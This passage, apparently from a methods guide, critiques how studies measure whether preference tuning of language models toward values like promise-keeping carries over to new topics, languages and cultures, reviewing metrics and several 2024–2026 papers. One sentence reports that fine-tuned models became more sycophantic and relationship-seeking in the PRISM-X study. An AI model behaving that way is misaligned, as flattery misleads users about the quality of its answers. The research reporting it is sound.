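| Llama 2 7B Chat | 49.91% → 99.58% | 13.84% → 19.97% | 50.74% → 52.92% | 4.4% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 49.51% → 99.66% | 23.69% → 27.81% | 51.01% → 55.04% | 8.0% |

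Under this definition, a model can succeed on a pair without ranking it correctly. Suppose that before training, the concert answer that keeps the promise has a log-likelihood of −45 and the one that breaks it has −40. If training raises the first to −44 and leaves the second unchanged, the difference goes from −5 to −4 and the pair counts as a success. The promise-breaking answer is still about 55 times as probable under the model.

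The condition is the same as asking whether the implicit reward ranks the preferred answer higher, because

$$\Delta_{\text{policy}} - \Delta_{\text{ref}} = \frac{\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The 99.6% can therefore be compared with the implicit-reward accuracies of 73% to 79% that Lin and colleagues found in domain on standard preference datasets. The models and data differ, but a gap that large fits the suspicion that the GPT-4o pairs are unusually easy. The 99.6% also means that training shifted the model's preference toward the chosen response in nearly every held-out pair.

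The paper reports starting scores of 44% to 50%, but the formula should give 0%. Before training, a model and its reference are identical, so the two differences are equal and none of the pairs should count. Small rounding differences between two runs of the same model may have decided each comparison, which would give a score near or below 50%. Or the researchers may have used ordinary ranking accuracy for the untuned models.

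If the second explanation is right, the Llama 2 models started out ranking the pairs no better than chance, and a low starting OPA in the revised results would reflect wrong rankings as well as narrow margins. Even then, answer length might explain the wrong rankings, since summed log-likelihoods favour shorter answers. The evidence is consistent with both readings of the 27%.

The in-domain score fell from 99.6% to 78–89% between versions, but the later version tested against a stricter definition. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, so the drop does not mean that the result got worse.

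### Why the second benchmark understates what carries over

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) created UF-P-4 for *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, a study of how to train reward models for people who disagree. They started from UltraFeedback, which scores each answer on helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. They then simulated four users, one for each quality, who always prefer the answer that scores higher on their quality. Removing the pairs on which all four users agreed, along with each user's ties, left about 7,500 pairs per user.

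The rest is deliberate disagreement between users. If the helpfulness user prefers one answer and the honesty user prefers the other, the same pair appears with opposite labels. A model that doesn't know which user is asking cannot match both labels. It can match only half of the labels when the four users split two against two, and at most three quarters when they split three against one.

Poddar and colleagues found this hard even when they trained on the benchmark itself. An ordinary reward model built on GPT-2, a small, old language model, ranked 53.48% of the test pairs correctly. Their own method, which infers a user's preferences from two to eight earlier choices, reached 61.49%. Larger models might do better, but these results suggest that a good score is not far above guessing.

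The first version's models, trained on other data, scored 52.9% to 56.0% on UF-P-4, about the same as the ordinary reward model trained directly on it. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and measures. The best result of Poddar and colleagues was 11.5 points above guessing. A rise of 4 points is about a third of that margin, but only about 8% of the in-domain gain.

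Under the revised scoring, a model that guesses on UF-P-4, with margins between 0.2 and 2 whenever it is right, would have an OPA of 17%. The revised scores of 19% to 22% could therefore come from rankings only slightly better than chance, or from better rankings with narrow margins. If margins tend to be narrower on UF-P-4 than on the training data, OPA will be lower there even if ranking accuracy is the same.

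The choice of baseline also changes the share. Using 50% as "no effect" for the first version's models, instead of their puzzling starting scores, raises the shares in the table from 4–9% to 6–12%. The revised figures give 2–4%. All of these shares are small, so it is fairly safe to conclude that most of the measured gain stayed in domain, but they vary too much to support a claim that exactly 3% of value alignment generalizes.

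UF-P-4 is also only partly out of domain. Its questions, answers and labelling method are new, but two of its four qualities, helpfulness and truthfulness, closely match qualities in the training data. It doesn't test a new culture, a new language or a moral value such as keeping promises. A high score would have shown that a preference for certain kinds of answer carries over to another dataset.

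### What the models wrote

The OPA scores concern answers that someone else wrote. The first version used the Semantic Preference Matching Rate (SPMR) to evaluate the model's own answers. A separate program turns the model's answer and the preferred answer into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The model's answer counts as a match if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings is above 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

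No model reached 32% after training, even though OPA was above 99% for all four. The chat models gained 6.1 and 4.1 points, while the base models gained 20.7 and 25.2. Much of the base models' gain may come from learning to write like an assistant. The chat models could already do that, so their smaller gains probably better reflect how much the preferences changed what the models wrote.

SPMR is a poor measure of values, however. An answer can recommend keeping a promise but miss the threshold because its wording and practical advice differ from the reference answer's. An answer that recommends the concert might also come close to the reference that recommends helping the friend, because the two answers in the rewritten concert pair share a topic, a format and many words. A low SPMR therefore doesn't prove that training failed, but the scores don't support the idea that the models write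 preferred answers 99% of the time. Counting how often each generated answer was closer to the preferred reference than to the rejected one would at least have made the measure depend on the difference between them.

Liang and colleagues used a more direct measure, Preference Alignment Accuracy (PAA). A model receives a person's profile and a question and writes an answer. A judge model then receives that answer, the person's preferences and the preferred reference answer, and outputs yes or no for whether the answer fits the preferences. PAA is the share of yes outputs. The revised paper uses three judge models and checks their outputs against human decisions.

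PAA is closer than SPMR to measuring what a developer cares about, but its single yes-or-no decision is lenient because a sensible all-purpose answer may fit almost anyone's preferences. The judge may also rely on how closely the answer resembles the reference. In the first version, the researchers used PAA to compare three existing models, GPT-4o, Doubao-1.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3, across countries, and used OPA and SPMR for the models they had trained.

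GPT-4o scored 97.2% for Turkey, 5.6% for Brazil and 0% for Honduras. The Brazilian score may reflect the ratings of only one or two people, because 5.6% is one success in 18, and one participant with six conversations would contribute 18 items. The researchers warn that the results show trends in their sample and do not represent nations. In a similar test, the number of people matters more than the number of items, because 18 items built from one person's ratings are far from 18 independent observations.

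### The abstract and the table

According to the first version's abstract, LoRA and DPO can "significantly enhance" value alignment both in domain and out of domain. In domain, this is true of the implicit reward, but the written answers improved much less. The out-of-domain claim rests on gains of 2.2 to 4.4 points on a benchmark where guessing scores about 50%. The revised gains of 1.2 to 2.3 points support an even more modest claim, that training on these pairs slightly improved scores on one other dataset.

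The introduction presents the rise from 44.08% to over 99.60% as evidence of practical value "in guiding cultural adaptation". The 44.08% figure is the one that doesn't fit the formula. The results table also has no breakdown by country, so it cannot show that the trained models adapted to any culture. Every item includes a country of birth, so the data could support such a test if the test set has enough people from each country.

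### A minimum report

A developer who trains a model to give promises more weight can avoid most of these problems by reporting a few simple measurements on the held-out pairs and on at least one dataset from another source.

The developer should first report ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher log-likelihood. It should be calculated the same way before and after training, and the report should state whether the log-likelihoods are sums or averages per token. The developer can add the implicit reward for the trained model, although it has no meaningful baseline. Margins belong in a separate column, for example as a median. If accuracy goes from 78% to 80% while the median margin goes from 1 to 15, readers can then see that training widened the margins but barely changed accuracy. For the second dataset, it helps to report how well a model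 does when trained on that dataset directly. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a gain of two points is most of the possible improvement or a small fraction of it.

The report also needs answers the model wrote itself, judged by people who don't know which model produced them. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, offers a good pattern. The researchers invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked to four models side by side: an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model, a version trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences, a version that also learned a representation of each participant, and a model that received a description of the participant in its prompt. The participants saw labels such as "Model A", and the researchers shuffled the models' positions and assigned new labels for each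 of the four conversation topics.

People preferred both fine-tuned models to the ordinary and prompted models. Training on each participant's own preferences helped surprisingly little beyond training on the pooled data. The fine-tuned models were also wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Participants favored these habits in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues worry about their effects over time. If judges were asked only which answer they prefer, a promise-trained model could look successful because it had become more flattering. The judges should therefore answer the same separate questions used in the blind audit of the training pairs.

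Such a test need not be very expensive. The PRISM-X sessions took 52 minutes on average at £12 an hour, or about £5,500 for all 530 participants before platform fees. A developer with fifty judges would pay about a tenth of that. Replacing the judges with a model is riskier. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, it recovered the overall order of the four models, but its individual judgements matched participants' choices much less well than those choices matched the participants' own earlier ones. It was also more biased than people towards answers in certain positions. A model may be good enough to choose between saved versions of an adapter, with people judging the final one.

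The comparison needs two baselines. One is the untuned model, ideally a chat model, so that learning to answer questions doesn't count as learning a value. The other is the same model with the written rule about promises in its prompt. If the prompted model does as well as the trained one, the adapter has done little more than shorten the prompt. In PRISM-X, fine-tuning beat prompting even though the prompted model used 38 times as many tokens when answering. But those prompts described a person's background or preferences, and a direct instruction to give weight to promises might be easier to follow.

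The developer should train with at least three random seeds and report each result, because a gain of one or two points can come from the order of the training examples. The size of the test set also limits precision. With 500 independent pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points. At an accuracy near 50%, a 1-point margin requires about 9,600 pairs. Testing both models on the same pairs makes smaller differences detectable. If several pairs come from the same person or original scenario, however, the uncertainty is larger than these figures, and the developer should calculate it with the pairs grouped by person or scenario.

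## Testing on new topics, languages and cultures

UF-P-4 differs from the training data in several ways. A developer learns more from tests that each change one thing, such as the topic, the language, or the culture whose norms decide the right answer. To interpret such a test, the developer needs both the model's score on the new domain before training and the generalization gap after it.

### Three changes of topic

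In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on one domain and tested them on a related one. They started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B and used LoRA at rank 16 for every run. They set $\alpha$ to 256, eight times the value given by the rule $\alpha = 2r$, so their results may not hold exactly at more usual settings.

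| Task | Training domain | New domain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Reddit posts | News articles | How often a judge prefers the model's summary to a human one |
| Advice | A Reddit forum on engineering | A Reddit forum on cooking | How often a judge prefers the model's answer to the one forum users favoured |
| Safety | Requests about cybercrime | Requests about violence and physical harm | Share of answers that OpenAI's moderation system does not flag |

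GPT-5-nano judged the summaries and advice. On 60 items from each forum, it agreed with individual human annotators 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

The researchers compared SFT with five kinds of preference training: DPO, PPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) drops the reference model and adds to the SFT loss a term that compares the odds of the two answers. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and each answer's score is compared with the group's average:

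$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. GRPO and PPO are online methods, while DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline.

### Why the gap needs a second figure

The table shows Llama's win rates on summaries, in percent, after training on Reddit data only. The last two columns compare each trained model with the untuned one.

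| Training | Reddit | News | Gap | Gain on Reddit | Gain on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | – | – |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | 14.60 | 20.11 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | −0.67 | 43.73 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 17.60 | 42.82 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 44.90 | 42.13 |

DPO, GRPO and PPO scored within two points of one another on news, so the gaps between their Reddit and news scores differ because their Reddit scores do. DPO's gap is more than eight times GRPO's. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialize too much in the training domain, but DPO's close fit to its training pairs raised its Reddit score far above the others without making its news summaries noticeably worse.

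The untuned model already had a gap of 29 points. If $S_0$ and $T_0$ are its scores on the training domain and the new domain, and $S_1$ and $T_1$ are the scores after training, then

$$(S_1 - T_1) - (S_0 - T_0) = (S_1 - S_0) - (T_1 - T_0)$$

The gap therefore grows by the gain on the training domain minus the gain on the new one. For DPO, this is 44.90 − 42.13, or 2.77 points, and almost all of the gap existed before training.

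Other runs in the study show that the gap can be misleading on its own. One ORPO run had a smaller gap than DPO, 25.66 points, but won only 35.30% of the comparisons on news. In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama with SFT on news and then DPO on Reddit preferences. Adding SFT on Reddit between those stages raised the news score from 56.82% to 65.56%, but the gap grew from 11 to 26 points because the Reddit score rose even more. A tiny gap can also mean that training didn't help. One OLMo model had a gap of one point after DPO, but it scored 41.10% on Reddit, compared with 41.78% for the untuned model.

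The same can happen with a value. Suppose an adapter raises the share of answers that recommend keeping a promise from 50% to 90% for promises to friends, and from 20% to 55% for promises to lenders. Training did carry over to lenders, since the 35-point gain there is almost as large as the 40-point gain for friends. But the gap between the two has grown from 30 to 35 points, and the developer should not expect 90% everywhere.

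The gain is also easier to interpret because it compares two models on the same test. The gap compares scores on Reddit with scores on news, where the human summaries differ in style and quality, so a 58% win rate against one set is not necessarily a worse performance than 90% against the other.

Even so, the 42-point gain on news doesn't show that the preferences themselves carried over that well. The SFT stage, which used Reddit summaries, accounts for 20 of those points, and DPO without that stage appears to have reached only 38.29% on news. Part of the rest may come from the base model simply learning to write a complete, readable summary. SFT on news summaries, with no preference training, reached 54.90%, slightly below the result of SFT and DPO on Reddit data together.

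### Small gaps with little to carry over

On advice, the gaps were close to zero, and Karouzos and colleagues describe this task as largely unaffected by the change of topic. But the untuned Llama model already won 61.37% of the comparisons on cooking. After SFT and DPO on engineering answers, it won 61.45%, so the training had no measurable effect on its advice about cooking.

The judge also missed a difference in style because its instructions covered only helpfulness. When someone asked why recipes put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a model trained on engineering answers gave a long explanation of how dripping fat causes smoke and fires. The researchers wrote a second set of instructions that told the judge to look also for a professional culinary manner and ordinary kitchen terms instead of engineering jargon. With these instructions, the DPO model's win rate fell to 57.62%.

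They see this as evidence that the first judge overlooked when answers were in the wrong style for the domain. That is probably part of the explanation, but a model trained with SFT on cooking answers lost almost as much under the new instructions (3.49 points). Ordinary forum members may not write like professional cooks, so the second judge may have penalized amateur writing as well as engineering talk.

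An adapter trained on promises to friends could fail in a similar way. It might advise a company to honour a supply contract because "your friend is counting on you". A judge that checks only whether the answer favours keeping the promise would accept this, but someone who knows the business would see that the model had carried over the wording of its training data as well as the value.

Of the three tasks, safety is the closest to a moral value. After SFT on cybercrime data, the share of safe answers to violent requests was about 40%, compared with 32.90% for untuned Llama and 48.22% for untuned OLMo. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that refusing cybercrime requests does not carry over to violence. The GRPO results suggest instead that Llama had learned little about refusing cybercrime requests, so there was little to carry over. With a reward model trained on cybercrime pairs, GRPO raised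 Llama's safety score from 38.40% to 43.90% on cybercrime and from 32.90% to 39.50% on violence.

More of the gains carried over when training worked better. KTO, applied directly to the OLMo base model, raised the safety score from 35.94% to 74.52% on cybercrime and from 48.22% to 76.49% on violence. DPO, applied the same way, raised it by 19 points on cybercrime and 10 on violence. The researchers suggest that KTO may have benefited from learning whether each answer was desirable. DPO learns only which of two answers is safer, and the safer answer to a request for malware, for example, can still be dangerous.

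### Labels from a larger model

A developer who has prompts from the new domain but no preference labels can use a larger model to generate the labels, a technique called pseudo-labelling. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write three answers to each prompt, then marked all three as preferred and the original human answer as rejected. In a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano favoured the larger model's answer more than 96% of the time.

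This produced the best results on all three tasks. To test whether the benefit came from the better answers or from the new domain, the researchers also had the same large model write answers to Reddit prompts. Llama's win rates after SFT and DPO were as follows.

| Training data | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 89.87% | 58.09% |
| Large model's answers, Reddit | 90.52% | 62.88% |
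| Large model's answers, news | 95.79% | 78.50% |

Better answers alone added about 5 points on news. Using news articles added nearly 16 more, so most of the benefit came from matching the domain. A tenth of the pseudo-labelled data was almost as effective as all of it, with a win rate of 77.08%, but the full collection was large, at some 287,000 articles.

After this training, news is no longer out of domain. The score of 78.50% measures how well the model learned from news data, but not how well it would handle a topic that neither dataset covers. The judge, GPT-5-nano, is also a problem because it strongly preferred the large model's writing, and a smaller model can raise its win rate by copying that style.

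The summaries became much less varied, a sign of the copying. The researchers generated 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured semantic diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between the summaries' embeddings. Diversity was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit, 0.24 after SFT and DPO on Reddit, 0.07 after DPO with pseudo-labels, and 0.25 after GRPO with pseudo-labels. Summaries of unrelated articles also started to look alike, which a judge that sees one summary at a time can't detect. About 10% of the DPO model's summaries followed a template that began with "The article discusses", compared with 10.5% of the large model's and about 0.2% of human summaries.

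Pseudo-labelling did not always make DPO safer. OLMo scored 95.64% on violent requests after SFT on the large model's answers, but adding DPO on the pseudo-labelled pairs reduced this to 63.14%. Scores with KTO and ORPO stayed above 95%. Razin and colleagues saw a similar loss of refusals after DPO when both answers in a pair were refusals. The same could have happened here, because the procedure labels the original answer as rejected even if it is safe.

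If the preferred answers about promise-keeping came from a machine and the rejected ones from people, training would mostly teach the model to write like a machine. The larger model should instead write both answers in each pair, under opposite instructions, as in the pairs of Bhatia and colleagues.

### Comparing methods on a second set of tests

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared how well PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO generalize, using LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. They trained on a mixture of general instructions and safety data, then tested on held-out items and five other datasets. Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer.

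The researchers separately scored factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity, which here means offering a useful alternative when refusing a harmful request. Human annotators checked 1,920 of the judgements and agreed with 98.4% of those on safety but only 63.2% of those on conciseness, so the safety results are more reliable than the conciseness results.

All the methods were about equally factual in domain, but DPO and KTO held up best on new datasets. DPO and PPO were strongest on safety, while ORPO's safety score dropped sharply out of domain. DPO therefore did well on the kind of test where Karouzos and colleagues found a large gap for it. The two studies used different models, data and measures, and factual accuracy may carry over better than a preferred style of summary. Neither study supports a general rule that DPO generalizes better or worse than online methods.

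Janiak and colleagues also include wrongly refused requests in their safety score. In Karouzos and colleagues' moderation test, a model that refused everything would count as perfectly safe. A test of promise-keeping has the same weakness if keeping the promise is always the right answer. It should include promises that would cause serious harm if kept, where the written rule favours breaking them.

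### New wording and new languages

In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) trained models directly on conflicts between values. They used GPT-4o to write 12,000 dilemmas, each with two options. In one, a teenager discovers that a younger sibling has been lying about homework and must either tell their parents or keep the secret. Agarwal and Choudhury trained separate models to put honesty above justice, justice above autonomy, or autonomy above honesty. They also used Google Translate to translate the dilemmas into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese.

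The researchers trained LoRA adapters on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights, using SFT in some runs and DPO in others. For each pair of values and each language, they used 3,200 dilemmas for training and kept 400 for testing. The model answered A or B, and the prompt did not include which value to prefer. The untuned models were right about half the time, mostly because they tended to pick whichever option came first.

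After SFT, accuracy was above 98% on the held-out dilemmas for every value pair and language, and DPO gave similar results. Six of the researchers' peers helped write another 60 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of values, to test the models on new wording. The SFT models scored above 90% on these, and the DPO models did slightly worse.

The 98% is an in-domain result, since GPT-4o wrote the training and test dilemmas from the same list of 20 kinds of situation. Part of the gain must also come from learning to read both options instead of picking the first. Some dilemmas may also contain clues to the answer. In the homework example, the option that favours honesty includes the words "an honest discussion", so a model could choose it without weighing the options. The same example describes a conflict between honesty and fairness, but the paper labels the second option as respect for autonomy. A second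 model, Gemini 3 Flash, proposed edits to about a third of the dataset, which suggests such problems were common in the first draft.

The human-written dilemmas are a better test because the people who wrote them had no reason to reproduce patterns in GPT-4o's writing. But they keep the same value pair, two options and one-letter answer. Each pair has only 20 items, so a score of 18 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 70% to 97%. Agarwal and Choudhury call the evidence preliminary.

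The researchers trained a separate model in each of five languages and tested it in that same language. They found that LoRA can teach the same preference in any of the five, but this is not evidence that a value carries over from one language to another. Transfer would be easy to test with their dataset, because the training and test items match across languages. A developer could train a model on the English items, test it on the Hindi ones, and compare the result with a model trained in Hindi.

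There is reason to expect some loss across languages. Razin, Lin and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward performed worse on French and Spanish translations than an explicit reward model did. Even without further training, the same instruction can have different effects in different languages. When Agarwal and Choudhury instructed OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to put honesty above justice, it chose the honest option 92.2% of the time in Chinese but 61.8% in Hindi, slightly below its Hindi rate of 64.5% with no instruction.

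They also tested whether a trained preference could be separated from the skill of answering in the right format. Subtracting the base model's weights from the trained model's gives the change that training made, called a task vector:

$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

The researchers tried to reverse the preference by reversing the whole vector, but this produced garbage because it also reversed the model's ability to follow instructions. To isolate that ability, they averaged the task vectors of two models trained on opposite preferences for a different pair of values. The opposite preferences should largely cancel, leaving what the two models had in common. The researchers then removed this shared direction from $\Delta$, reversed the rest and added the shared direction back. The resulting models preferred the opposite value and, in most cases with the 3-billion-weight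 model, kept at least 96% of the accuracy of direct training. Training had therefore changed something specific to the preference as well as the model's ability to follow the format.

But combining two preferences did not produce the third preference they imply. If a model puts honesty above justice and justice above autonomy, it should put honesty above autonomy. When the researchers combined the vectors for the first two preferences, the model's choices on the third were close to random. A developer who trains one adapter to rank promises above comfort and another to rank comfort above status should therefore test whether the combined model ranks promises above status, not assume that it does.

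### New cultures

The translated dilemmas in *Geometry of Values* keep their English labels, and Agarwal and Choudhury say they did not adapt them to other cultures. A model that prefers honesty to autonomy in the Hindi dilemmas has learned the label, which may not match what people in India would choose.

Researchers often adapt a model to a culture by training it on answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and values. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that training on survey answers alone can make cultures look more alike in the model's answers and can interfere with its factual knowledge. Adding cultural descriptions from Wikipedia and scenarios from the NormAd dataset consistently made the cultures more distinct, but its effect on other tasks varied. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language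 Models* (2025) had models role-play conversations in social situations from a given culture, then trained on those conversations and the intentions behind them. This improved cultural value alignment in several models.

If adaptation wrongly makes cultures look alike, an ordinary score may not show it. Suppose an untuned model matches people's answers in two countries 60% of the time, and a developer trains a separate adapter for each country.

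| Adapter | Tested on country A | Tested on country B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on country A | 80% | 74% |
| Trained on country B | 73% | 79% |

In these invented figures, each adapter gains about 20 points on its own country. But the adapter for country B does nearly as well on country A's questions, so only 7 of the 20 points are specific to country A. The rest may come from learning the survey format or from answers that people in both countries share. The first adapter's generalization gap is only 6 points, which would be good for a value meant to hold everywhere but suggests that the training mostly failed if the adapter is meant to represent one country.

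### Choosing the held-out domains before training

A developer who chooses the test domains after seeing the results can easily end up with the ones that make the adapter look good. Writing the plan first helps prevent this and makes the developer decide where the value should apply. The plan below is for the promise-keeping adapter, whose written rule covers friends and relatives and makes an exception for serious harm.

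| Test set | What differs from training | Result to expect if training worked |
|---|---|---|
| New promises to friends from the same source | Nothing but the items | Large gain |
| Promises to friends, by other writers | Wording | Nearly as large a gain |
| The same items in Spanish | Language | Similar gain, if Spanish speakers accept the labels |
| Promises to customers and lenders | Topic | Decide before training whether a gain is wanted |
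| Promises that would cause serious harm | Right answer | No rise in advice to keep them |
| A new topic in Spanish, by other writers | Topic, language and wording | Some gain |

The last set is closest to real use, where several things change at once. The sets that change one thing at a time help explain a poor result on the last set. If the adapter does well on new topics in English but badly on familiar topics in Spanish, the language is the likely cause.

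People who know the domain should check its labels before anyone trains the model. For another culture, people who live there should answer the questions without seeing the original labels. Where they disagree with the labels, the developer has to decide whether the adapter should follow the original rule or local judgement, and score the model's answers accordingly. Questions on which they disagree with one another are poor tests of either the original rule or local judgement.

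The next step is to check the test questions for overlap with the training data. A test question that only replaces the concert in a training question with a football match is hardly new. Comparing embeddings catches many such near-copies and gives a rough measure of how far each test set is from the training data. Janiak and colleagues compared their test and training prompts this way. One of their test sets was harder than the training data but not very different in wording, so similarity shouldn't be the only measure of distance.

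The developer then runs every test on the untuned model. If it already recommends keeping the promise 95% of the time in some domain, there is almost no room for a gain, and the developer should write harder questions. The developer can also set aside some items from each new domain for training to find out how large a gain is possible there.

Measuring the gap between domains as precisely as a single score takes more test items, because the gap contains the sampling error of both scores. With 500 independent items in each domain and scores near 75%, the margin of error is about 4 points for one score and more than 5 for the gap. A gap of 3.79 points, like GRPO's, would be too small to distinguish from zero with test sets of that size.

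Finally, the developer should divide the new domains into two groups, using one to choose $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of epochs, and the other only after those choices are final. If the developer picks the adapter version that does best in Spanish, its Spanish score will overestimate how well the value carries over to new domains. Only a language or topic that played no part in the choice can test that fairly.

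## Testing whether stated values reach judgements and actions

An adapter that does well on new topics and in new languages may still affect only what the model says about promises. Separate tests have to show whether it also affects how the model judges other people's conduct and how the model itself acts. *Survey-to-Behavior* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025), later revised and retitled *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tests whether trained values carry over from the model's ratings to its judgements and actions. The study uses LoRA with SFT, not DPO, so most of its results are only indirect evidence about DPO. The revised version, from October 2026, adds a comparison in which DPO had almost no useful effect.

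### Lowering one value at a time

The researchers began with 594 short descriptions of things a person might care about, eleven for each of 54 goals, such as being honest or being loyal to friends. They grouped the goals under 20 values in the first version and under Schwartz's original ten in the revised one. Each adapter learned to rate one value's descriptions 1 out of 6 and to keep the model's original ratings for the rest. In the first version, each adapter took about three hours to train on one graphics card.

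They also trained a control model on the unchanged ratings. Training on many survey questions with one-digit answers could change a model's behaviour whatever the digits are, and comparing with the control removes that effect.

The table shows the average results over all the values that the researchers lowered.

| Model | Fall in held-out ratings, first version | Fall in held-out ratings, revised | Shift in Reddit verdicts, first version | Shift in Reddit verdicts, revised |
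|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.03 | 2.39 | 2.9 points | 10.6 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.24 | 2.57 | 11.4 points | 18.5 points |
| Falcon3 7B | 1.87 | 2.26 | 0.9 points | 5.1 points |

The two versions differ in their values, LoRA rank and scoring, so the higher figures in the revised version don't show that the method improved. Within each version, the ratings fell by similar amounts in all three models, but the verdicts moved much further in Qwen than in Falcon, a difference that a developer couldn't have seen from the ratings alone. The change in ratings was fairly specific to the target, since the ratings of other values moved by only 0.18 to 0.56 points on average in the revised version.

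### How the Reddit test scores a verdict

To build the test of judgement, GPT-4o read each Reddit post and picked the value that people's verdicts would most depend on. It then predicted the verdicts of someone with a high standard for that value and someone with a low standard. In one post about dependability, friends had lent the writer an infant car seat. The writer's basement flooded, workers threw the seat out, and the friends later asked for it back. Someone with a high standard for dependability might blame the writer, while someone with a low standard might not.

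The possible verdicts are "at fault", "not at fault" and "neutral", and the revised version scores the change in their probabilities as

$$\text{PG} = \sum_i w_i\left(p_i^{\text{trained}} - p_i^{\text{control}}\right)$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 for the verdict that fits a low standard, 0 for the verdict that fits a high standard, and 0.5 for the third. Suppose the control model gives the car-seat post probabilities of 0.50 for "at fault", 0.30 for "not at fault" and 0.20 for "neutral", and the trained model gives 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. The gain is 0.06 plus half of 0.04, or 8 percentage points. "At fault" is still the most likely verdict from both models, so a gain of this size need not change the usual verdict. The half weight is somewhat generous, but Nie and colleagues found the same pattern when they set it to zero.

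The labels are a bigger concern than the formula. A model assigned both the value and the two expected verdicts, and a wrong label makes a correct shift look like a failure. In the revised study, people checked 290 labels and found them generally reasonable, which supports the average result more than the result for any one value. Some values also had too few posts for a reliable estimate, but dependability had 500, so its results are among the more reliable.

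### Raising a value is harder

The main experiments weakened a value, but most developers want to strengthen one. In the revised study, Nie and colleagues also trained models to rate the target value 6. Verdicts moved in the intended direction by 3.6 points in Llama, 2.1 in Qwen and 0.6 in Falcon, which were smaller shifts than the 10.5, 18.3 and 5.0 points seen when they lowered values.

One suggested explanation is that the models had little room to move because they already gave most values high ratings. If a model rates promise-keeping at 5.5, training it to answer 6 adds only half a point. This limit comes more from the survey format than from the value itself. A model that rates promise-keeping highly may still advise breaking a promise when something better comes up, and preference pairs about such conflicts can target that advice directly.

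The DPO comparison used the same amount of data and the same Reddit test. Verdicts moved by 1.1 points in Falcon, −3.6 in Llama and 0.3 in Qwen, far below the results for SFT. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations as it runs without changing its weights, mostly did no better. DPO may therefore not work everywhere SFT does. But a survey dataset is unusual training data for DPO, so the comparison is weak evidence of how DPO would perform on thousands of pairs of written advice.

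### Dependability moved and politeness did not

In the first version, lowering dependability shifted the verdicts as expected, but lowering interpersonal conformity, which covers politeness and respect for elders, shifted them in the wrong direction in all three models. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to training statements that were too narrow. The statements on politeness concerned habits such as saying please and thank you or smiling at strangers, but GPT-4o had given the same label to posts about complicated relationships. One post describes a dispute that good manners would hardly settle, between two people who wrote fan fiction together and fell out over criticism, pride and who owned a character.

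This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. Both values had 22 descriptions, so the amount of material doesn't explain the difference. Narrow training should also leave verdicts on unrelated posts unchanged, but these verdicts moved the wrong way in every model. Wrong labels could cause that, and so could a general change in how often a model blames the writer. Such a change would count as a success for some values and a failure for others, depending on which verdict GPT-4o expected. Running the dependability adapter on the politeness posts would help separate these causes. If it moved those verdicts just as far, the shift would have little to do with politeness.

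In the revised study, the broader conformity value again failed to transfer in all three models. The study tested a different explanation, that the wording of the statements matters. Nie and colleagues counted words and found that 74.5% of the conformity descriptions contained terms of constraint, such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", while only 20% contained terms of action, such as "choose" and "support". They had GPT-4o rewrite these descriptions in terms of action and, for values that had transferred, rewrite the descriptions in terms of constraint. The table gives the shift in verdicts, in percentage points, before and after rewriting.

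| Value | New wording | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Action | −3.6 → 3.6 | −2.4 → 2.8 | −3.0 → 2.0 |
| Benevolence | Constraint | 3.5 → −0.6 | 9.0 → 1.3 | 14.0 → 10.4 |
| Universalism | Constraint | 3.6 → −0.2 | 8.2 → 2.2 | 14.6 → −11.8 |

GPT-4o was instructed to keep the value and scope of each description. Conformity improved even though its topics were no broader, so narrow topics were not the only obstacle, but they may still explain why the improved shifts remained small. Rewording also shifted Qwen's verdicts on universalism by 26 points, which suggests that a result can depend on how the training statements are phrased. Someone training on statements about promises should therefore write most of them as things a person does ("I turn down a better offer when I've already said yes") and train a second adapter on reworded statements to check whether the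 result holds.

### From verdicts to moves in a game

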